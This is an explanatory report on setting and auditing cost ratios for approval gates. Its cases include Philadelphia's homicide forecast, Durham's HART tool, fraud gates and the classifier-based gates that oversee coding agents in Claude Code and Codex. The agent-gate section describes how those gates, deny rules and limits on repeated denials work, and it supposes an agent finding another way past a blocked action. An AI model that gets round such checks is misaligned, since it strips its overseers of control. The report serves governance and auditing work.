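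### Ten to one in Philadelphia

In 2005, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer had 150 to 200 cases, so most people had little more than a monthly appointment. The department agreed to create a special unit with fewer than 20 cases per officer and services such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and it wanted to know whom to put there. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting tool, which forecasts whether someone will be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision.

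Here, a miss is someone the tool doesn't flag who later faces such a charge, and a false alarm is someone it flags who doesn't later face one. Flagging corresponds to rejection by a gate, so $R$ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm.

The researchers discussed these costs with department officials several times. The officials regarded misses as very costly and were not especially troubled by false alarms. They thought the main loss from a false alarm was the expense of more intensive services, and that those services might be a good idea anyway because the people flagged were also likely to commit other serious crimes. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", they seemed to agree that a miss was about 10 times as costly as a false alarm.

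Berk and colleagues don't report the exact question or how many officials answered it. The officials' reasoning also leaves out the person under supervision, who might not want extra appointments or to be labeled a likely murderer. Only officials supplied the ratio, although *False positives vs. false negatives* (2022) later studied public opinion on the same question.

The tool is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case. Berk and colleagues built the ratio into the forest by changing the mix of charged and uncharged people in the data for each tree. They adjusted the mix by trial and error until the forest made 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses, or about 9.5 false alarms per miss, which they considered very close to the target of 10 to 1. They also tried ratios between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1. The results changed too little for the officials and other stakeholders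 to express misgivings, which suggests that nobody was strongly attached to the exact ratio of 10 to 1.

Berk and colleagues then ran the forest on 33,190 people whose records they hadn't used to build it.

| | Later charged | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

About 6.3% of the flagged people later faced a charge, compared with 1.0% of everyone. The forest's predictions were clearly better than chance, but these figures don't establish whether flagging these people was worthwhile at a cost ratio of 10.

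### Seed's recalculation

Paul Seed, of King's College London, added up the costs in a letter to the journal. Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values for prediction*, counted each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10:

$$2{,}193 \times 1 + 198 \times 10 = 4{,}173$$

If the department flagged nobody, it would have no false alarms and would miss everyone who was later charged. Seed put the number of people missed at 348, for a total of 3,480, while the published table has 345, for a total of 3,450. With either count, the tool did worse than flagging nobody by the officials' own ratio.

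The forest prevents 147 misses at the price of 2,193 false alarms, so it beats flagging nobody only if

$$R > \frac{2{,}193}{147} \approx 14.9$$

| Cost ratio $R$ | Total cost with the forest | Total cost of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,173 | 3,450 |
| 15 | 5,163 | 5,175 |
| 100 | 21,993 | 34,500 |

Seed added that he wasn't proposing a public policy of flagging nobody, and that the officials might have set the ratio too low. None of the ratios Berk and colleagues tried, from 7 to 12, would have been high enough.

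Seed traced the problem to a confusion between a ratio of costs and a ratio of error counts. A cost ratio of 10 means that preventing one more miss is worth up to 10 extra false alarms. The figure to compare with $R$ is therefore the number of false alarms for each miss that the forest prevented, which was 14.9 on the new cases. Berk and colleagues instead divided the total number of false alarms by the number of misses that remained, which gives 2,193/198, or 11.1, close to the target.

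Even random flagging can meet a target ratio of false alarms to misses. If the department had flagged 9.5% of the 33,190 people at random, it would have expected about 3,122 false alarms and 312 misses, a ratio of 10 to 1. The total cost would have been about 6,240, far higher than if it had flagged nobody.

Seed would fix this by applying the usual threshold, 1/(1+$R$), to each person separately. At a ratio of 10, that means flagging anyone whose risk is above 9.1%. The flagged group's average risk was 6.3%, so many of its members must have been below that threshold. Some were probably above it, and a stricter setting of the same forest might have done better than flagging nobody. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence against the setting than against the forest.

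It also weakens one of the paper's arguments for using a random forest. Berk and colleagues compared the forest with logistic regression, an older method, which flagged only two of the 30,000 people in the training data. But they used a 50% cutoff, and hardly anyone has a 50% chance of facing a homicide charge. Seed pointed out that a cutoff of 9.1% would work with logistic regression too. Even with the 50% cutoff, logistic regression had a lower total cost on the training data than the forest did, 3,211 compared with 3,614.

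Berk, Sherman and colleagues replied in the same journal in *Authors' response* (2010). Later forecasting papers have used both approaches. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) describes setting a ratio of 2 by moving the cutoff of a logistic regression to 0.33, which is Seed's rule. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) describes tuning algorithms until the table of errors approximates the target ratio, which is the practice Seed criticised.

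### What the ten was a ratio of

Berk and colleagues write that the purpose of the department's forecasts was to allocate scarce resources, not to decide who should go back to prison. Seed's description of a false alarm as holding someone in prison without need doesn't match how the department used them.

The mistake doesn't affect Seed's arithmetic, which uses the department's own ratio, but it affects whether 10 is a sensible ratio. If a false alarm meant prison, a ratio of 10 would justify locking up almost 10 people who would never face a homicide charge in order to stop one who would. But if a false alarm means therapy and a less busy probation officer, a ratio well above 15 seems easy to defend. So Seed's suggestion that the ratio was too low is more convincing under the department's description of a false alarm than under his own.

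The same forecast can be used for decisions in which a false alarm does much more harm. Philadelphia judges asked for the homicide forecasts to help them decide on bail. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) reports that Pennsylvania's parole board later began using machine-learning forecasts. In parole, a false alarm can keep someone in prison who would have behaved well after release. Berk and colleagues acknowledged that many people would find the tool's false alarms far too frequent to justify punishment or extra restraint. A ratio that officials gave for extra services can't guide decisions about bail or parole.

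Studies still reuse cost ratios from earlier work. *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events* (2019), a study of violence between partners, also sets the ratio at 10, building on earlier forecasts of domestic violence, and calls it "a place holder". *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets* notes that stakeholders usually agree on costs quickly, but that different groups might choose different ratios. Colleagues in one department may agree quickly only because they share a point of view.

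The break-even of 15 also depends on Seed's assumption that every correct flag prevents a homicide, when the special unit could only try to prevent it. If the unit succeeded one time in four, a correct flag would save a quarter as much, and the break-even would rise to about 60. Berk and colleagues left the unit's effect as an open question. Emily Tiry wrote in *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's 2017 digest of the study, that the department would need an evaluation before anyone could conclude that the unit reduced homicides.

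The other assumption is that all 2,193 people who were flagged but not charged were false alarms. According to Berk and colleagues, fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest, so some of these people may have killed or tried to kill someone without facing a charge. Suppose that for every person charged, another did the same without being charged, in the flagged and unflagged groups alike. The forest would then have 294 correct flags and 2,046 false alarms, for a break-even of about 7, and it would pass the department's test after all. These scenarios are invented, but they show that to judge a setting, a team needs to know what the labels miss and what happens after a flag, as well as the elicited ratio and the error table.

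### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

In 2016, Durham Constabulary began trialling the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Geoffrey Barnes, one of the researchers behind the Philadelphia forecasts, developed it with the force, using records of about 104,000 custody events (arrests that brought someone to a police station). HART is a random forest of 509 trees that classifies each suspect as "high" if it forecasts a serious offence within two years, "moderate" if it forecasts a less serious one, and "low" if it forecasts none.

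People in the moderate group could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. Fair Trials, a campaign group that wants to ban such tools, reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled* that people in the high group could not. Someone wrongly rated high could therefore lose the chance to avoid a criminal charge, a heavier loss than unneeded therapy.

Sheena Urwin, who worked for the force, tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 in a master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016). Urwin explains that the organisation decides the cost ratios. The force most wanted to avoid forecasting "low" for someone who went on to commit a serious offence. But the thesis doesn't give the ratios the force chose, and the "cost ratios" in its results are ratios of error counts, as in Philadelphia.

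Using three groups also makes it harder to elicit the force's values. HART can make six kinds of error, rather than the two possible with two groups, so stating those values in full would take five cost ratios.

The table shows the results as shares of all 14,882 events.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Less serious offence | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
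| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

HART's forecasts were correct 62.8% of the time, down from an estimated 68.5% on the data used to build the model. In an article from the University of Cambridge, Barnes instead described HART as "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error". That error is a forecast of "low" for someone who then commits a serious violent offence.

The 98% covers only the people in the low group, 2.4% of whom went on to commit a serious offence. Since 11.9% of all suspects did so, a tool that forecast "low" for everyone would have scored 88% on the same measure. The 98% also excludes the serious offenders HART put in the moderate group, where they could qualify for Checkpoint. HART put 47% of the people who committed serious offences in the low or moderate group, compared with 27% on the original data.

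When HART was used on a new group of suspects, its ratio of "very cautious" errors (a forecast of "high" for someone who committed no offence) to "very dangerous" errors (a forecast of "low" for someone who committed a serious offence) rose from 2.2 to 3.1. The model was unchanged, and the ratio rose because the suspects and their later offences were different. Urwin concludes from the rise that HART became more cautious. But arresting different people doesn't change the force's values, which is another reason not to infer a cost ratio from error counts.

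The table does allow a rough estimate of the cost ratio implied by the force's setting, if all that matters is whether HART forecast "high". Compared with never forecasting "high", HART identified 931 people who committed serious offences and wrongly put about 1,820 others in the high group, a break-even ratio of 2.0. Compared with always forecasting "high", it missed about 835 serious offenders and correctly kept about 11,300 other people out of the high group, a break-even ratio of 13.5. The setting is therefore better than both alternatives if missing a serious offender is between 2 and 13.5 times as bad as a false "high". The force could have asked its officers, or the people it arrested, whether that range matched their views.

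Urwin collected forecasts from custody officers, who didn't see HART's. Over 888 custody events in autumn 2016, the officers forecast "high" 6% of the time and HART 15%. Urwin suggests that the officers avoided both extremes and may not have been applying any cost ratio. They may instead have thought a false "high" was worse than the force did, or simply thought fewer of the suspects were dangerous. We can't tell from their forecasts which explanation is right, and this problem is common when inferring values from what people do.

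A later comparison covered people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%, according to Thompson (2022), *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Fair Trials called HART's figure no better than flipping a coin. A coin flip is the wrong baseline for three outcomes, but it is close to a reasonable one, since forecasting "moderate" for everyone would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. Overall accuracy is also a poor test of HART because it counts all errors equally, and the force built the tool on the view that they are not equal.

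Thompson says Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and meet ethical and legal requirements. Fair Trials, using figures from a freedom-of-information request, says Durham used it from 2016 to 2021. By Fair Trials' count, Durham assessed about 12,200 people more than 22,000 times, and 3,292 of the forecasts were "high". If HART was right about as often as it was in 2013, roughly 2,200 of the "high" forecasts were wrong. Durham hasn't released figures on how many people it prosecuted after a forecast.

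### What carries over to approval gates

An elicited ratio applies to a particular action and its consequences, not to a risk score. A company that gets a ratio of 40 for deleting branches can't reuse it for sending emails to customers, just as Philadelphia's ratio of 10 didn't apply to bail decisions. The question used to elicit the ratio should describe what happens after each error, including to people outside the company.

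Seed's distinction applies here too. Suppose a team with a ratio of 40 sees that its gate made 400 false rejections and 10 false approvals last month. If there would have been 15 false approvals without the gate, the gate prevented only 5, and made 80 false rejections for each one. That is twice the team's ratio, so the gate doesn't reflect the team's values, even though the monthly totals match the ratio. The team should loosen the gate or improve its risk model.

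Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, drew up a checklist for police forces after studying HART. It includes whether a force can justify the tool's percentages of false positives and false negatives, and how it would justify a precautionary approach to false negatives if the tool takes one. The owner of an approval gate could answer the same questions, but "we err on the side of caution" wouldn't be enough without a ratio.

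Other features of the two cases don't transfer as well. A gate that blocks a deletion stops it, at least until the agent finds another way, whereas a probation unit may intervene and still fail to prevent a murder. The discount for an intervention that may not work is therefore usually smaller for a gate. Feedback on false rejections is also much faster. Philadelphia had to wait two years to learn whether a forecast was right, but a programmer may notice an unnecessary block within seconds. A company can show people a week of real errors and ask for the ratio again.

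However, once a gate blocks an action, nobody learns for certain whether it would have caused harm. Berk's team and Urwin didn't face this problem because they tested their tools on people whose cases predated the forecasts, so they could see what everyone went on to do. A company can get around it by first recording the gate's decisions without enforcing them, much as Durham recorded HART's forecasts without showing them to custody officers. That is reasonable for low-risk actions, but for dangerous ones somebody else has to stop the harm during the trial.

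The people affected by a gate's decisions may matter most. A coding agent that is wrongly blocked usually retries, but a person who is wrongly declined for a payment or a loan may have no easy way to object, which makes the case look more like Durham's.

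## How companies set, record and audit the constants

Once people have agreed on a cost ratio, someone has to put it into the gate, record it and check later that the gate still uses it. Companies that run approval gates have published a fair amount about who controls the settings, but much less about the ratios behind them.

### Who controls a coding agent's gate

The vendor writes the first version of the rules, and customers can change some of them. The table draws on Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode and on OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's reviewing agent.

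| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the default policy | Anthropic | OpenAI, which publishes it as open source |
| Administrators can | Add rules, choose the starting mode, remove auto mode | Replace one section of the policy, impose requirements that users can't override |
| Users can | Add rules, switch modes, retry a denied action | Write their own policy, subject to the company's, and approve one retry of a denied action |
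| After repeated denials | The user approves actions by hand after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Anthropic writes its rules in plain English and sorts them by whether the user can override them. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action whatever the user wants. A "soft deny" rule blocks an action unless the user specifically asks for it. One such action is a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

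Developers can't delete an administrator's rules, but they can add exceptions that override a soft deny. Suppose a company thinks a bad deployment is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary block, and adds a soft deny for deployments. If a developer adds an exception for deployments, the company's ratio no longer has any effect on that developer's machine. Anthropic warns that the combined rules are "not a hard policy boundary". An administrator who wants such a boundary has to write a hard deny, or a separate rule that Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

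A customer's effective ratio can also change without anyone there deciding to change it. Customers who keep Anthropic's built-in rules receive its revisions with new releases. If a customer writes its own list and forgets to include the defaults, it loses every built-in rule in that list. For hard denies, that means losing the rule against sending data to outsiders. OpenAI's policy is easier to track because anyone can compare the published versions.

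The limits on repeated denials also reflect a judgement about false rejections, since they cap how long the gate can hold up someone's work. When Claude Code reaches its limit, the decision passes to the user, and users approve 97% of the prompts they see. An agent that keeps proposing dangerous commands may therefore face a weaker check than the one that blocked it, although a user who has just seen three blocks may look more carefully than usual. In Codex, an action that the user approves for a retry still goes back to the reviewing agent, which can refuse it again.

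OpenAI (2026) combines requirements that its staff can't override with settings that vary by team. It also logs users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of each action. An auditor could use such logs to count errors, but couldn't compare them with a ratio of loss constants, because the policy is written in words and sets no such ratio.

### Making automated approval the default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode started as an optional research preview for Team customers. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another mode kept it, though some saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers stayed on manual approval, and Anthropic has promised to email their administrators before that changes. An administrator can make manual approval the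 default, but users can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator removes it.

To support the change, Anthropic cited its study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. In each session, the vendor changed only the text of one permission prompt to show a dangerous command, so the command never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and the classifier stopped 937.

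| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, though not on what. People protecting their own projects might have been more careful.

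The classifier missed far fewer dangerous commands than the testers did. But the study included no harmless commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have received a perfect score of 1,053, and its results can't be used to justify any particular cost ratio.

The switch may still be right, since the classifier could well make fewer errors of both kinds than a tired user does. If so, we can't infer the ratio Anthropic has in mind from the switch. For that, we would need to know why Anthropic chose this version of the classifier over a stricter or looser one.

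Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, but because of the same problem, this is at best a rough indication of how much interruptions reduce productivity. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

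### Risk appetite at Meta

Each organisation inside Meta sets the cutoffs for RADAR, the company's automated code review, according to what Adams and colleagues call its "risk appetite". One organisation set the cutoff for bots so loosely that the risk score hardly matters, and it relies on the language model's review instead. One of Meta's AI tools writes routine code changes from preset instructions. Meta exempts a set of instructions from human review only if, over the past 60 days, its changes caused no production incidents and engineers seldom reversed or rejected them.

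Meta relaxed one cutoff from the 25th percentile of risk to the 50th, and RADAR then approved 60% of eligible changes. Changes that RADAR reviews are reversed a third as often as other changes and cause production incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues take this as a sign that the looser cutoff hasn't harmed safety, but acknowledge that the comparison isn't a causal estimate.

The evidence for the looser cutoff is weaker than it looks from those fractions. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so they should cause fewer incidents even if its review adds nothing. The published rates also cover everything RADAR has reviewed, with no separate figures for before and after the cutoff changed.

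To judge the looser cutoff, Meta would need the incident rate among the changes it newly exempted, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Suppose one in 20,000 of them causes an incident that a human reviewer would have prevented. The looser cutoff is then worthwhile if an incident is less than about 20,000 times as bad as waiting for a human review. An organisation could ask its engineers whether they agree with that ratio.

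It would also need a figure for the wait. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Their other figure, a 35% reduction in median review time, is more usable.

### Setting tolerances before the results arrive

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a more explicit procedure, in which companies agree on thresholds for an AI system before anyone sees its test results. The owner of the business process, the owner of the model, and the risk function that oversees them both must agree on two thresholds for each measure. A system that fails an outer threshold doesn't go into use. One that passes the inner threshold on every measure can expand without extra controls, and any other system runs with restrictions. The comparison uses the pessimistic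 end of the confidence interval, so a lucky result on a small sample isn't enough to pass.

Agreeing thresholds in advance makes it harder to adjust them to suit a favoured model. Ali and colleagues piloted this approach at a global bank, where two models drafted sections of credit memos. The limits on unsupported statements were 10% and 5%, and the models scored 1.6% and 3.2%. The bank didn't record the sample sizes, so we can't tell how reliable those results are. Writing the thresholds down was still useful because it exposed two that were in the wrong order. The limit on irrelevant text was 50% for the minimum standard and 55% for the supposedly stricter one.

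Separate thresholds don't determine how to weigh one kind of error against another. When Ali and colleagues combined the measures into an index with equal weights, Llama 4 scored 2.59 and Gemini 2.5 scored 2.45. When they put more weight on unsupported statements and citations, they reported that Gemini led by 2.62 to 2.37. Those weights add up to 1.15, but Gemini still leads, by 2.38 to 2.31, if the four smallest are reduced to bring the total to 1. The bank therefore has to decide whether it cares more about unsupported statements, where Gemini did better, or about missed policy requirements, where Llama did. Ali and colleagues recommend that the bank set the weights in advance too.

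Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, start from a failure rate that the operator of an agent is willing to tolerate. Their company makes a gate that stops asking for permission once a person has approved a type of action enough times in a row. They derive the number from the operator's tolerance, $\varepsilon$. If the true failure rate were $\varepsilon$, the chance of $N$ successes in a row would be $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Requiring that chance to be no more than 5% gives

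$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

A tolerated failure rate works like an approval threshold, so it also implies a cost ratio, which the last column adds.

| Tolerated failure rate | Approvals needed in a row | Implied $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 2% | 149 | 49 |

By the same formula, ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, a rate that would suit only an operator with an $R$ of about 3. Taneja and Weber acknowledge a weakness in their method. A person approved every action in the record, so a clean record may show that the reviewer was good at catching mistakes, and the gate then removes that reviewer. The different tolerances are also only a suggestion, since the company's product applies one threshold to every type of action that can earn an exemption.

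*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a different kind of setting for firms that blend an AI system's recommendation with one from an established process. The firm chooses a penalty for relying on the AI when the situation is uncertain, unstable or potentially damaging. A cautious firm can raise the penalty without changing the AI model. Dixon calls such settings "governance appetite" and argues that firms can review, audit and calibrate them.

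These penalties are harder to discuss than a cost ratio. A manager can say whether one bad approval is as bad as 50 needless blocks, but doubling the penalty has no such plain meaning. Dixon's measure of danger also contains its own estimate of the loss in each possible situation, so an auditor would have two sets of numbers to check.

### Reviewing the cost matrix itself

The most direct proposal is in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026), which argues that banks and payment firms should review the cost matrix when they approve a fraud model. Firms usually examine the model's accuracy or how much fraud it catches, but the cost matrix determines which errors the model gives the most weight to avoiding.

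They treat fraud as the positive class, so their $c_{FN}$, the cost of a missed fraud, is $C_{FA}$ in this report, and their $c_{FP}$, the cost of declining an honest customer, is $C_{FR}$. The ratio they discuss, $c_{FP}/c_{FN}$, is therefore $1/R$. They would require three things before a firm deploys a fraud model and each time it retrains one.

1. The firm writes down both costs, or the ratio between them, and a function separate from the team responsible for the model's accuracy approves them.
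2. The firm tests whether the model wrongly declines some groups of customers more than others, focusing on groups that correlate with legally protected characteristics. The test uses the approved costs, not overall accuracy.
3. The firm keeps a version history for the cost matrix, separate from the model's, so that a change in the costs appears as a change of policy and not as part of a routine update.

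The separate approval matters because firms may price the two errors unequally. A missed fraud appears as a definite sum on a loss statement, but a wrongly declined customer may move to a competitor, and the lost business is spread over years and hard to trace. Aldridge and Krawciw say that firms therefore price fraud carefully and often leave the harm to declined customers out of the model's objective.

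If they are right, many payment gates are too strict. Suppose a missed fraud costs $100 and declining an honest customer costs $10, but the firm counts only the $2 it spends handling the complaint. Its $R$ is then 50 instead of 10, so its threshold is 2.0% instead of 9.1%.

Aldridge and Krawciw offer no data on how firms set these costs, so the claim remains a plausible hypothesis. Some research on card fraud fits it, such as work that set the cost of a false alert equal to what it costs to investigate one. Stripe is a partial counterexample, because it shows merchants how many payments a new setting would accept as well as how much fraud it would block.

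Aldridge and Krawciw's argument for testing groups separately is better supported, though it rests on a simulation. They set the cost of a missed fraud at 1 and of a false decline at 0.1, so the gate declines any payment with a fraud risk above 9.1%. After retraining, the simulated model gives higher risk scores to a group that makes up 30% of payments but is no more prone to fraud. Staff then adjust the gate to keep the overall decline rate at 12.5%, which Aldridge and Krawciw describe as standard practice.

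| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers declined, affected group | 11% | 25% |
| Honest customers declined, everyone else | 11% | 5% |
| Fraud loss per payment | 0.023 | 0.024 |

Alarms on the overall decline rate, the fraud loss and the total loss did not go off in the next 200 batches of 1,000 payments. An alarm based on how far the wrong decisions were from the threshold went off after 13 batches. The total loss barely changed, partly because the cost matrix gave a wrongly declined customer only a tenth of the weight of a fraud. A firm that sets that weight too low will also be slower to notice when its model starts wrongly declining more customers.

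The group test is harder to run on real payments than in a simulation, where the researchers know which declined payments were honest. A firm has to find out some other way, for instance by letting through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline.

Aldridge and Krawciw also found that of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 disclosed a formal governance policy for it. Others may have unpublished policies, but based on this figure, a reviewed and versioned cost matrix would probably be new to many firms.

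The next table sets the practices that companies already follow beside those that exist mainly on paper.

| Procedure | Status | States a cost ratio? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for Claude Code and Codex | In use | No |
| Risk percentiles for each organisation at Meta | In use | No |
| Thresholds agreed before results (Ali and colleagues) | Piloted at one bank | No |
| Tolerated failure rate for each type of action (Taneja and Weber) | Proposed | Indirectly |
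| Penalty weights as governance appetite (Dixon) | Proposed, with tests on simulated and historical market data | No |
| Approved and versioned cost matrix (Aldridge and Krawciw) | Proposed | Yes |

### An audit of one invented gate

An audit can combine these procedures. For example, a hypothetical online shop has a gate that declines any card payment with an estimated fraud risk above 2%. In one quarter the shop receives a million payments, of which 10,000 are fraudulent.

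To measure the gate's errors, the shop lets through a random tenth of the payments it would otherwise decline. The auditor uses this sample of 640 frauds and 9,360 honest payments to estimate the errors the gate would make at three cutoffs if it declined everything above each cutoff. Each declined honest payment counts as 1 in the total loss.

| Cutoff | Frauds missed | Honest payments declined | Total loss at $R$ = 10 | At $R$ = 24 | At $R$ = 30 | At $R$ = 49 |
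|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (current) | 3,600 | 93,600 | 129,600 | 180,000 | 201,600 | 270,000 |
| 4% | 5,280 | 35,280 | 88,080 | 162,000 | 193,680 | 294,000 |
| 10% | 6,880 | 11,880 | 80,680 | 177,000 | 218,280 | 349,000 |

The auditor first looks for a stated ratio. In January, the shop's risk team approved a policy that prices a missed fraud at $120 and a wrongly declined payment at $5. The ratio $R$ is therefore 24, and the threshold is 1/25, or 4%. The auditor also asks the developers whether they weighted the training data, since that could have already applied the ratio.

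The live gate's cutoff is 2%, which implies an $R$ of 49 if the scores are calibrated. The error counts allow a check that doesn't depend on calibration. Compared with a 4% cutoff, the 2% cutoff stops 1,680 more frauds and declines 58,320 more honest payments, or 34.7 for each extra fraud stopped. Choosing the 2% cutoff makes sense only if $R$ is above 34.7, so the implied ratio is well above the stated one by either method.

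The settings history explains the gap. An engineer lowered the cutoff from 4% to 2% during a wave of fraud in March, and nobody raised it again. A history of model versions would not have shown this, because the model hadn't changed. At the approved prices, the stricter cutoff adds a loss of 18,000 × $5, or $90,000, per quarter.

The approved ratio might be wrong, so the auditor asks the fraud, sales and customer service teams for their own ratios, which range from 10 to 30. The 2% cutoff is never the best of the three in that range, though this is less certain near 30 because, given sampling error, the true break-even could be anywhere from about 30 to 41. The choice between 4% and 10% depends on whose ratio the shop uses, since the 10% cutoff is better when $R$ is below 14.6.

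Next, the auditor compares honest customers who recently moved to the country, who make 150,000 of the payments, with other honest customers, who make 840,000. At the 2% cutoff, the gate declines 20% of the newcomers' payments and 7.6% of the others'. At 4%, the rates are 10% and 2.4%. The looser cutoff halves the newcomers' rate and narrows the gap from 12.4 percentage points to 7.6, but it raises their risk of a wrong decline from 2.6 times the others' to 4.1 times. A shop would therefore report progress if it monitored only the gap, but the opposite if it monitored only the relative rate.

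Part of the difference comes from a fault in the scores. About 10,000 of the newcomers' payments scored between 4% and 10%, but of the 1,000 included in the random sample, only 20 were fraudulent. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, below the 4% threshold, so the gate should approve these payments without any change to the ratio the shop has already approved. Approving them would spare 9,800 honest payments, let through 200 frauds, and reduce the newcomers' rate of wrong declines from 10% to 3.5%. Across all customers, 6.4% of the payments in this range were fraudulent, so an overall calibration check would have found nothing wrong. The developers should look for whatever feature of the model penalises a short address or card history.

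Finally, the auditor compares the losses assumed in the policy with the actual losses. Missed frauds cost the shop an average of $130 each, close to the assumed $120. Over the following six months, customers whose payments the gate declined brought in $13 less profit each than similar customers whose payments went through in the random sample. The policy had assumed $5. The actual losses give an $R$ of 10 and a threshold of 9.1%, so the 10% cutoff now looks better than 4%.

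The shop can return to the 4% cutoff at once, because its risk team has already approved the ratio behind it. Moving to 9.1% would change the shop's policy, so the risk team should approve the move and record it as a new version of the cost matrix. The $13 measures only the shop's lost profit, not the loss to a newcomer who can't pay for a winter coat. The risk team would have to decide whether to count that loss.

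## Risk appetite statements and acceptable risk in regulation

In the audit example, the shop's risk team could set the cost of a missed fraud without outside approval. Banks and the largest AI developers have less freedom, because regulators expect them to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. But these rules mostly concern a firm's total losses or a model's most dangerous capabilities, and none of those discussed here requires a firm to state a cost ratio.

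### Five terms for acceptable risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The FSB's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) define risk capacity, appetite and limits because firms and countries were using the words differently. The table adds two related terms and uses an invented payments firm as an example.

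| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | The most risk a firm can take before it breaches its capital, liquidity or other obligations | The firm could lose $20 million in a year and still meet its capital requirement |
| Risk appetite | The total amount and types of risk it is willing to take, within its capacity, to achieve its aims | It is willing to lose up to $5 million a year to fraud |
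| Risk limit | The part of the appetite that it allots to one business line or type of risk | Online payments may lose at most $3 million |
| Risk tolerance | No settled meaning: either readiness to bear a risk or the permitted deviation from a target | Monthly fraud losses may run 10% over plan before the board hears about it |
| Acceptance criterion | A test that the remaining risk must pass before something goes ahead | A new fraud model goes live only if it misses at most 5% of the frauds in a test |

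The FSB avoids the term "tolerance" because different authors use it in slightly different ways. "Acceptance criterion" isn't one of its terms either, but the idea is central to several newer AI rules.

Capacity and appetite are easy to confuse. The firm in the table has the capacity to survive a $20 million loss, but that doesn't mean it should risk one. Its appetite of $5 million caps only the losses from false approvals, so it doesn't show how the firm weighs those losses against the harm of rejecting honest customers. The firm could stay under the cap by turning away a thousand of them or a million.

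### What a bank's board has to approve

The FSB wrote its principles mainly for firms whose failure could endanger the financial system, though supervisors can apply them to smaller ones. Each firm should have a written risk appetite statement. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help draft it, and the board must approve it. At some firms, senior managers approve the statement and the board only "notes" it. The FSB observes that boards tend to understand the statement better when they approve it themselves. It suggests that supervisors read board minutes to check that the directors didn't "rubber stamp" what management proposed.

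The risk appetite statement needs numbers that the firm can divide among its business lines, such as losses relative to earnings, capital or liquidity. It should also describe risks that are harder to measure, including damage to reputation, misconduct and money laundering. The FSB warns firms against setting limits just by comparing themselves with competitors or adopting the legal maximum. That warning would also apply to the researchers who took their cost ratios from earlier papers.

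In these principles, the FSB wants firms to consider the interests of depositors and policyholders when they set their risk appetite and limits. It names several measures of harm to the firm but none of harm to customers. It also asks firms to share only non-confidential information about their framework with outsiders, so a customer may never see the risk appetite statement.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its "heightened standards", in Appendix D to Part 30 of the federal banking regulations, apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC expects each of these banks to have a written risk appetite statement with quantitative limits that address earnings, capital and liquidity. The limits should be tight enough that the bank reduces its risk before any of the three is in danger.

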